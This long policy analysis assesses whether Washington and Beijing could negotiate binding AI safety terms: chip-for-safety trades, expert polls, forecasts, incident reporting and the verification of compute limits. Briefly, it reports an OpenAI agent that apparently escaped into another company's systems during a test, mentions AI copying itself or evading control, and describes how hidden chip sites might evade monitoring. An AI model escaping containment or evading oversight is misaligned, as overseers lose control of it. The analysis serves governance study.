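In a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would loosen those controls in return for measures such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from thieves, or holding back the most dangerous ones from open release. The two halves of the trade are very different:

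| | What it would give | Can the other side check? | Can it take this back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Permission to buy more or better chips | Easily, by counting deliveries | It can stop future sales but can't recover chips already sold |
| China | Testing, security and release rules | Only in part | Yes, and perhaps secretly |

Singer, who opposes such a deal, also considers a grand bargain to relax the whole AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. He would rather both sides discuss extreme risks out of self-interest. The table suggests why many Americans agree with him. China could take the chips, use them for years and quietly neglect the tests. And if China would run the tests without a deal, to protect itself, Washington would gain nothing by making one.

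Some also argue that trading chips for safety promises would make AI less safe. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, argued in a May 2026 memo that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less testing. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* adds that, on this view, both governments might become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

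Few people defend exactly this trade, but critics of export controls make most of the arguments a defender would need. MacCarthy's *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026) calls the controls a policy of the past that only speeds up China's drive to make its own chips. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that controls on chips and hardware won't by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. If the controls are losing their effect, the United States would give up little by relaxing them and should do so while it can still get something in return. A defender could add that Washington can approve sales in stages and stop if China fails a test.

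This defence implies, awkwardly, that China shouldn't give up much for something it soon won't need. MacCarthy says Chinese authorities don't want American chips in their AI systems, because Washington could exploit the dependence whenever it liked. They would rather put up with weaker Huawei chips for a while.

Sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, are a small test of whether Beijing will accept American conditions. Fudan University scholars cite a Reuters report that Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies of up to 75,000 chips each, or up to about 750,000 in total. The American government wanted a share of the revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering. By late May Nvidia had delivered none. The scholars conclude that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market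 access.

Trading chips for safety would be the strictest kind of conditional approval, since each delivery would depend on whether Washington was satisfied with China's safety work. So Beijing might reject the trade even if Washington proposed it. Beijing seems to want the controls lifted as a matter of fairness, or at least to be able to complain about them. Chinese companies, some of which have turned to smugglers for chips, may be more willing to accept such conditions.

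### Who would negotiate?

Beijing's choice of officials also suggests that it isn't preparing for a safety treaty. It gave the talks to He Lifeng's trade team partly to give Bessent a counterpart, but the choice suits a government that wants to discuss chips, because these officials already argue with Washington about export controls.

A safety treaty would need other officials. Those at China's internet regulator and its science and industry ministries know how the country supervises AI, and the foreign ministry handles treaties. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which companies and universities understand the most advanced AI while governments hold the power to act. If treaty lawyers and AI regulators began to appear alongside He Lifeng, that would be a better sign of Beijing's intent than more speeches about human control.

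Ratification is much less of an obstacle in Beijing than in Washington. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratifies important treaties, and it doesn't defy the party leadership. If Xi wanted a binding agreement, he could get it ratified, and no term limit would force him to leave it to a successor.

### Cheap offers or real concern?

One reading is that Beijing risks little by calling for governance, because it can rely on Washington to refuse. Euronews put the contrast between the two leaders on 19 November in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi looked responsible without giving anything up. American hawks go further and suspect that China uses dialogue to buy time to catch up. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) attributes this view to the Council on Foreign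 Relations, an American think tank, among others.

The best evidence for this reading comes from cases where Washington was not the obstacle. As far as the official account shows, China left limits out of WAICO. It also declined to endorse the 2024 declaration on military AI, which Washington supported. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, blames Beijing as well as Washington and the AI industry for a September summit that "chose ceremony over action".

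The other reading is that Chinese leaders are worried about AI and have started to act on it at home. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching a public chatbot capable of influencing opinion. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents to the government within hours. Beijing would therefore need less new law than Washington to meet a treaty duty to test models or report accidents, since testing is voluntary in the United States.

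However, the party's main worry in writing the chatbot rules was political content, so a company can satisfy the censors with a model that would help someone build a biological weapon. The rules also don't apply to models that a company uses only for its own research, where some of the greatest dangers might arise.

The growth of safety research is better evidence of concern about catastrophe. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said were similar to his company's. This makes Beijing's interest in AI safety more believable than it was in 2024. But a worried government can test and regulate its own companies without signing an agreement, so this interest doesn't show that Beijing wants obligations to Washington.

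Both readings can be true. Chinese leaders may sincerely fear losing control of AI and still prefer proposals that demand nothing of them, particularly when they believe that the United States wants to keep China behind. Their fear matters most for duties that would bind both sides equally and demand little of them. Incident reporting is the clearest case. It might even favour China at first, because while the most advanced models are American, Beijing might expect to receive more warnings than it had to send. The examples that Chinese writers cite are often American, such as Anthropic's Mythos model or the OpenAI agent that, in Xiao's account, reportedly escaped into another company's systems during a test.

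If Washington offered to negotiate a binding duty to report serious AI accidents, there is perhaps a 40% chance that Beijing would agree to talks. For limits on development with inspections, the chance is perhaps 5% to 10%, and most of that depends on the United States also relaxing its export controls. These are guesses, and they are less secure than the estimates for Washington because Xi, unlike Trump, has never had to say what he won't accept. They also can't simply be multiplied by the chance that Washington makes an offer, because an offer is most likely after a disaster that has frightened both governments, when Beijing would also be most likely to accept.

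## Which AI subjects do experts think the two governments could negotiate?

Experts who have rated AI subjects one by one are most hopeful about nuclear risk and about keeping AI-assisted weapons away from terrorists and criminals. But almost all of them were choosing topics for talks rather than rating treaty terms, and a topic can be good for talks without being suitable for a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander, for example, describe the dialogue they propose as "not a negotiation at all".

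### A poll of former officials and Track II participants

The most direct evidence is a small poll that Kimmel ran before the September 2026 summit. Thirteen people scored twelve possible topics for an official AI safety dialogue from 1 to 5 on both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that official dialogue would lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways US–China talks go wrong. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

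Seven of the 13 experts were former US officials whom Kimmel knew professionally and who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on Track II dialogue or AI safety, and Kimmel found them through professional contacts and referrals.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already made a statement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, the freely shared code that much of the world's computing relies on. The Track II group considered the topics more urgent and was more optimistic about nearly all of them.

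When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, these topics came out ahead:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI could enable
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The former officials gave the first three topics no better than an even chance of progress, so those topics must rank high because of their perceived value, the Track II group's optimism, or both. Software repair, one of the former officials' two favourites, isn't among the top topics. The combined list therefore doesn't show what experienced negotiators think is achievable.

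The former officials are probably the better guide to what governments will do because they have watched such dialogues fail, while people who volunteer for Track II meetings presumably believe that talking works. But the officials' pessimism comes from earlier arrangements, and within weeks of the poll the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel.

The exact order of the topics means little with so few respondents. If one of the seven former officials had changed a score from 2 to 4, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points on a scale only four points long. The gap between the two groups is more believable because it appeared on nearly every topic.

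Kimmel did not poll a matching group of Chinese officials, so the feasibility scores are mostly an American view of what Beijing would accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in both countries about the risks they see and how they would address them. According to the paper, the answers would probably be contradictory, with no clear majority, but the hope is that experts in the two countries would unexpectedly agree on some points.

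### What the two countries' documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Saad Siddiqui and seven co-authors, compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. The documents include government rules, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

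They read the documents line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 quotations by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries' views overlapped and settled their disagreements by discussion. They called an overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it also contained key differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings.

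| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, academics and others together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
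| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The overlap is strongest on subjects where a treaty would add least. For example, an American company can make its own chatbot more reliable without a promise from Beijing. A binding limit on frontier AI would probably depend on risk assessments, disclosure and controls on computing power, all of which are in the bottom row.

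Dangerous capabilities are in the middle row, although the overlap on weapons is fairly strong. Both countries' documents mention that AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but the two countries tend to treat this risk as different kinds of problem. A state-linked Chinese institute tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, and classified this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused instead on how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, but removed the reference from a later draft.

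This difference would matter in a negotiation. Training a model to refuse requests is enough if the problem is forbidden text, but not if the problem is what the model can do, because a thief who copies the model can train it to stop refusing. Both countries' documents do treat the theft of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, as a risk. There is less agreement on whether AI might copy itself or evade human control, which American documents discussed far more often.

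The American side of the comparison is out of date. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that common ground doesn't show where dialogue would be most useful.

Shared language also doesn't show that either government is willing to be bound. Washington and Beijing can both write that companies should test their models without wanting the other to have any say in the tests. Both also write that they want to work with other countries on AI governance, but according to the study, these statements are too broad to show whether the two positions overlap.

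The study recommends who should discuss each subject. Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Standards bodies would discuss the reliability of commercial products, and an industry group would discuss labels for AI-generated content. The study leaves computing power thresholds and model registration, the subjects closest to what a binding limit would require, to unofficial (Track II) dialogue. This is more likely because the governments weren't ready to discuss them than because unofficial dialogue was displacing official negotiations.

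### Subjects that are safe to discuss

A topic can also be suitable because discussing it does little harm. Guest and Williams used this approach to choose Track II topics for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They looked for topics whose discussion would be unlikely to spread knowledge of how to build AI with more offensive or dual-use abilities, or to reveal, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's AI is.

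In practice, a topic passes if people can discuss it without non-public information about particular systems or what they can do. Topics that pass include lessons from each country's regulation, red lines that no developer should cross, and some technical subjects, such as how to keep AI systems safe when they interact with one another. The details of how a company protects its model weights fail because they would help someone steal the weights.

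Neither criterion depends on whether the governments would agree. An international AI inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency easily meets both, since people can debate it using public information, yet it is among the proposals Washington and Beijing are least likely to accept.

Incident reporting has the opposite problem. Experts can safely discuss what should count as a serious incident, but a real report might reveal that an unreleased model had broken into a bank's network, which unofficial participants should not disclose. Guest and Williams don't object to governments choosing to disclose such information to each other. A binding duty would require governments to disclose it even when they would rather not.

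Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, raise similar concerns about joint research, which might make AI more powerful for everyone, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let one side plant a backdoor. They judge these risks to be lower for shared protocols and research on verification than for shared infrastructure and joint evaluations.

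Writing a protocol for reporting AI incidents reveals little, because a common definition of an incident and a rule about who must tell whom mostly record what both sides already know. That counts in favour of incident reporting as an early subject for negotiation, although sending an actual report could reveal more.

In the same analysis, Bucknall and colleagues identify a problem with the topic that came first in Kimmel's combined ranking. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon rely on knowledge that governments keep secret, and they warn that joint testing could leak it. The Carnegie Endowment has published advice that the two countries should start with tests for extreme risks. These views are compatible if the governments compare which dangers they test for and which results should stop a release, but keep the test questions secret. A treaty could require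 each side to run such tests, but neither would learn much about how good the other's tests were.

These studies are not fully independent of each other. Siddiqui co-wrote two of them, and Kimmel took some of the twelve poll topics from the document comparison. If the studies agree that a subject is promising, it may be partly because the same people keep proposing it.

### Forecasts of an agreement

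Forecasts address more directly whether the governments would agree to anything, although most don't separate the subjects. In June 2026, 144 people on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029".

That deadline is three weeks before Trump's term ends. The figure is well above the 1% or 2% that his administration's statements suggest for binding talks on such limits, let alone a finished agreement. The wording may explain some of the gap, since a political commitment could count as an "agreement". Forecasters also gain little by lowering an already small probability. Still, the fact that 144 people answered is a reason not to be too confident in the lower estimate.

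Two near-identical Metaculus questions about a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" have surprisingly different answers. One is *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). The other, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, asks whether such a treaty will "be signed by the US and China".

| Forecast | Question | By 2030 | By 2035 |
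|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2024 | Both are party to a treaty | 20% | 30% |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | Both have signed a treaty | 35% | 59% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | Both are party to a treaty | 19% | 30% |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | Both are party to a treaty | 16% | 25% |

Signing a treaty is easier than becoming a party to it, which usually requires ratification. The United States and China both signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, and neither has ratified it. But this difference probably doesn't explain a gap of almost 30 percentage points by 2035. Only 19 people had answered the question about signing, and only 22 had answered the question about becoming a party by August 2025, so a few enthusiasts could change either figure substantially.

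All the treaty forecasts in the table also predate the 2026 talks. Both questions cover "any" treaty, so a convention among a hundred countries might count, as might one that only monitors AI. The forecasts therefore provide very little evidence about a bilateral limit on AI development.

Separate forecasts for each subject would be more useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes such a project, in which Metaculus's professional forecasters judge confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information, that the two countries might take as AI enters nuclear command systems. Governments can usually adopt these measures without a treaty.

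The largest recent expert survey, by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, mostly from CFR members. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that the largest group thought a US–China agreement was the most likely driver of a binding multilateral framework for AI. This result is easy to misread, because the question in the survey's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, begins "If a binding multilateral AI governance framework emerges by 2035", and most respondents probably didn't expect one to emerge.

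Over 80% of the experts CFR surveyed predicted that the coherence of AI governance in 2035 would fall in the lower half of a scale whose top end meant enforced common rules that all major countries follow. Brandt and Segal call a US–China agreement "a dim prospect" in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Of the respondents, 84% were in North America and only 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, the same gap as in Kimmel's poll.

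### Subjects that might become binding

Turning a dialogue topic into a treaty requires specifying each side's obligations to the other. None of the studies does this in any detail, so the terms below are guesses at the simplest obligation for each subject.

| Subject | Possible binding term | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A human must decide on any use | Neither side would open its command systems to the other |
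| Serious AI incidents | Each side warns the other within a fixed time | A warning may reveal what a secret model can do |
| Weapons help for non-state actors | Companies must test for it before release | Testing is voluntary in the United States |
| Open-source software | Each side reports security holes that its AI finds | Intelligence agencies use such holes for spying |
| Frontier AI development | A ceiling on computing power for training | Each side fears that the other would gain an advantage |

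Nuclear weapons look like the easiest subject, because both governments already accepted the substance of the promise in their 2024 statement. Making it binding would require them to give up little, but it would also change little. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes using the statement as the starting point for a broader official dialogue on military AI. That would be more valuable, but the armed forces would have more to lose.

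Incident reporting is the best candidate that is mainly about AI. It isn't at the top of Kimmel's combined ranking or the document comparison, and disclosure is one of the areas of weak overlap. The case for it is that the governments have already agreed to build the channel, and that a short protocol on what to report would make a vague arrangement usable. Experts from the two countries have also practised defining terms. CISS lists three research reports on AI terminology from its dialogue with Brookings.

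The two governments' interests are closer on weapons and non-state actors than on almost anything else. Bessent's stated aim for the talks was to keep powerful models from non-state actors. AI Safety in China quotes Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, who said before the May summit that the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". Rivals sometimes accept binding rules that mainly affect others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they worked together on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during their own arms race.

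AI is a harder case because the dangerous technology belongs to companies, and a rule could hurt one country's companies more than the other's. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a ban on releasing dangerous ones would mainly affect Chinese developers, while a testing requirement would affect the two countries' developers more evenly.

The former officials also favoured repairing open-source software, which is probably better suited to cooperation than to a treaty. Kimmel suggests that a statement of principles might help, but notes that the work would require close cooperation. Each government would also have to give up security holes that its spies might want to use, and could easily keep the most useful ones secret.

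Limits on frontier AI development do not look negotiable for now. Kimmel is sceptical of Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries agree by 2029 to declare their computing power and pause AI training, because Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain China. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but questioned whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. If unofficial dialogue is displacing any binding talks today, they are much more likely to be about incident reports or weapons tests than about limits on how powerful AI can become.

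## What would make either government willing?

Within about a month in the spring of 2026, Washington went from ignoring the idea of AI talks with China to arranging them. A government can therefore change its mind quickly, at least about exchanging views. Neither government has yet been willing to accept binding limits on AI, so the evidence on what might change that comes mostly from nuclear history and from the reasons officials give.

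### Did Mythos restart the talks?

Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. The company said it had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities in operating systems and other software, Chen reported for Reuters. On 24 April a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's May visit to Beijing, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

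*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* cites American officials who said that shared alarm over the AI model Mythos had prompted discussion of an emergency channel. According to Chen, White House officials also acknowledged that systems like Mythos made such a channel essential. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had found the incoming Trump team uninterested in AI talks, but said in May that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

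The alarm seems to have reached the White House partly through the banks. Bessent met leaders of America's top banks, came away worried about their defences, and advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release. Lawder reports that the Treasury also worked with the 11 largest banks to patch their systems.

Beijing had its own reasons to worry. According to Semafor, Anthropic excluded China from early access to Mythos and refused a Chinese think tank's request to use the model. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described a government that praised open AI in public but privately feared a closed American model. Chen's source said China had itself proposed a formal dialogue, led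 by Bessent and Vice-Finance Minister Liao Min.

The rival explanation is that relations had improved and the leaders needed something to agree on. A year before the Beijing summit, the two countries were raising tariffs on each other to well over 100%. By the summit, they were behaving like "long-lost pals", in Semafor's phrase. The summit left out chip controls, which had helped to stall the Geneva talks. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing being in less of a hurry to get them lifted. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the New York talks in September also left out chip controls.

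Trump's behaviour fits this explanation fairly well. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* interprets his remarks in May as conceding that the two countries' cyber activities were comparable. If AI-assisted hacking had been his main worry, he might have pressed Xi harder.

Mythos explains the timing better. Trump and Xi had already met on friendly terms in Busan in October 2025, and the Chinese account of that meeting listed AI among possible areas for cooperation, but no official AI dialogue followed until after Mythos. The thaw in relations probably mattered as well. If Mythos had appeared during the tariff fight of April 2025, Washington would more likely have patched its banks' software and tightened its export controls without approaching Beijing. Officials also had a reason to stress Mythos, since a new danger let them change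 course without admitting they had been wrong to ignore the talks.

Whatever the causes, the shock led to only modest diplomacy. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the November dialogue still came "without a commitment to slow AI development".

### A serious incident

A disaster might do more than a warning like Mythos to make either government willing to negotiate. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a binding convention on reporting nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The United States and China had both joined it by 1988. By August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

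In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that a near miss, or an experiment that clearly demonstrated a severe danger, could have a similar effect without any deaths.

These precedents are less encouraging than they look, because diplomats had done much of the work before each crisis. Test-ban negotiations had run on and off since 1958, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl. The US and China have published nothing comparable for AI incidents, so if a crisis came next year, they might have no text to sign.

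A shock can also drive governments apart. Washington and Beijing spent much of the Covid-19 pandemic blaming each other for it. Countries didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until 2025, after the United States had left the negotiations.

There has already been a small AI example. A hacking incident linked to China led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Two weeks later the Trump administration let some "trusted partners" use one of them, Mythos 5, as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports. By July it was also considering restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Washington thus responded with its own controls, but the planned talks with Beijing still went ahead.

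The effect of an incident probably depends on who gets the blame. If criminals used an AI model to attack banks in both countries, a duty to share warnings would look useful to both governments. If Washington traced the attack to Chinese intelligence, it would be more likely to impose sanctions. A serious incident still seems the most likely route to binding talks within five years, and those talks would most likely be about incident reporting.

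### A change in who leads

People disagree about whether a large American lead makes negotiation more likely. Bessent thinks it does. Lawder reports that he said in May he didn't think there would be AI discussions if China were ahead. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers believe nearly the opposite, that Washington relies on pressure when its lead is large and seeks negotiations when it is small.

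In the spring of 2026 the American lead in AI was probably between six months and a year. Geopolitechs cites an American government evaluation that put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, the research group Epoch AI's average of seven months, and an estimate of six to twelve months by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

A small gap between American and Chinese AI gives Washington two reasons to want matching rules. If Washington makes American companies wait for safety reviews and China doesn't do the same, Chinese companies catch up faster. And restricting access to a dangerous American model does little good if criminals can soon get an equivalent Chinese one.

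Beijing's willingness depends on whether it expects to catch up with the United States in AI. Remler says leaders of China's top AI labs have complained about a shortage of computing power, and some have said they may never catch up. If Xi came to believe them, he would have a reason to accept a limit on both countries, because it would stop the Americans from getting further ahead. If he expects Chinese chips to close the gap in a few years, he would do better to wait.

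The Cold War suggests that rival governments are more willing to accept limits when they are roughly equal. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had caught up in numbers. But an AI lead is hard to measure and the next model might reverse it, whereas missiles are easy to count and slow to build.

A country that fears losing its lead may also prefer to race. In September Amodei called for stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment because of the dangers of China leading, according to *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded by warning against fear-mongering and confrontation. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports extending America's lead, partly to give the US more leverage in negotiations, but so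 far Trump has used the lead as an argument against regulation.

If the US lead in AI narrowed, Washington would probably become more interested in talks, but Beijing could become more inclined to wait until it had caught up. A change in the lead is therefore a less promising cause of talks than an incident, which could alarm both governments at once.

### Pressure at home

Americans became more worried about AI during 2026. Public attention to its risks surged in September after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. AP-NORC published a national poll in October under the headline "Most adults think AI is developing too fast".

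The surge had some effect in Congress, where Democrats asked Trump that month for a formal agreement with China. It had no visible effect on Trump, who attacked global control of AI at the UN in the same week. The poll also doesn't show that voters want a treaty, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want stricter rules for American companies without wanting to bargain with Beijing.

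Public pressure can influence a reluctant president, though it's hard to say how much. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Reagan opposed the freeze, but his negotiators opened talks with Moscow on cutting long-range weapons that month. Historians still argue over how much the movement contributed, and the big treaties came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power.

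People in the AI industry have pushed both for and against government involvement. In May even the suggestion of government oversight caused a backlash in Silicon Valley, and the White House assured companies that reviews would be voluntary. But Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo, an engineering company, builds such tools, so it has an interest in publicising the request. Still, a president who wanted limits could now cite the industry's request.

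The elections may matter more. After the November 2026 midterms, a Carnegie Endowment commentary on the new Democratic Congress said Democrats had "the gavel and the purse" but the executive branch still controlled foreign policy. Democrats can hold hearings on AI and try to fund verification research, but they can't make Trump negotiate.

Americans elect a new president in November 2028. A candidate could promise AI talks with China, though an opponent would surely call that weakness. The election also gives Beijing a reason to delay. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese observers doubt an AI agreement would survive Congress or a change of president, so China might make concessions and then lose what it got in return.

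Xi faces no election, and there are fewer signs of public pressure on him. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese participants in unofficial dialogue talk more about chip restrictions, content rules and copyright than about losing control of AI.

### How to check a limit on training

Suppose the two governments agreed to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

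The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has written a complete draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the proposed maximum.

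Checking compliance with such a limit would take roughly five steps:

1. Each government declares its AI data centres and the chips in them. Under MIRI's draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
2. Inspectors count the chips and compare the totals with manufacturers' records. This is practical because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the memory they need.
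3. Each data centre keeps records of its work. Devices on the network cables log what the chips send one another, and meters log their power use. The operator gives the other side a digital fingerprint of each record, which reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change to them.
4. Inspectors rerun random samples of the declared training in a secure data centre that both countries oversee. They also check that the declared work accounts for all of the chips' capacity, so that there is no room for a secret run.
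5. Each government looks for undeclared data centres, using satellites, electricity records, informants and inspections at short notice.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. No single layer has to be perfect, because a cheating government would have to defeat all of the layers in use.

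### The problem of hidden chips

Finding undeclared data centres will probably be the hardest step. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

The table combines their findings on detection with a rough calculation of how long a hidden site would take to reach two proposed limits if its chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed.

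| Hidden chips (in H100s) | How easy is the site to find? | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Satellites can usually spot it if nobody disguises it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Its cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or hotel's | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | It fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

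MIRI's limit would be very hard to police, because a site that satellites would probably miss could break it in a month. Two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which would be far easier to police because only huge sites could break it quickly enough to be useful.

But the easier limit wouldn't stay useful for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today would need only 10<sup>24</sup> a little over six years from now.

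This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research into better methods, a much more intrusive demand. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers. But a new idea is easy to hide because it can fit in a notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that published work on verification could also help people evade it.

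### What exists, and how long the rest would take

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness and counts physical inspection, power monitoring and analysis of trade data as usable now. The mechanisms a treaty would most need, including meters inside chips and ways to prove how a developer trained a model, are still in research.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran jointly inspected code on private data without revealing the data to one another. Harack thinks existing technology of this kind is probably good enough for commercial models, but isn't confident it would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China to break it.

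The most relevant pilots are small. Amodo is rerunning AI workloads on a single rack of Nvidia chips as a test. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without requiring either side to trust the other's chips. This method could supply the records for the third step but wouldn't help find hidden chips.

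*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising verification on export controls, for example by checking whether a buyer's line of business fits its declared use of the chips. That would give Washington a reason to develop verification tools even without a treaty. But Beijing might not trust tools that American officials had first used to keep chips out of China.

People developing verification systems mostly estimate that the work will take a few years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. Work on that scale doesn't seem to have started, so a reliable system before the early 2030s looks unlikely.

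Talks could begin much sooner. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, and their governments opened test-ban negotiations that October, while many of the technical problems were still unsolved.

### Is lack of verification a cause or an excuse?

Some American politicians say they can't accept limits without knowing whether China would keep to them. The fingerprinting paper reports that Vice-President JD Vance, asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Senator Jim Banks makes a similar argument against arms control for AI.

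Sometimes the objection is real. In 1974 Washington and Moscow signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate didn't approve it until 1990. By then the two countries had measured each other's explosions in a joint experiment and agreed on stricter checks.

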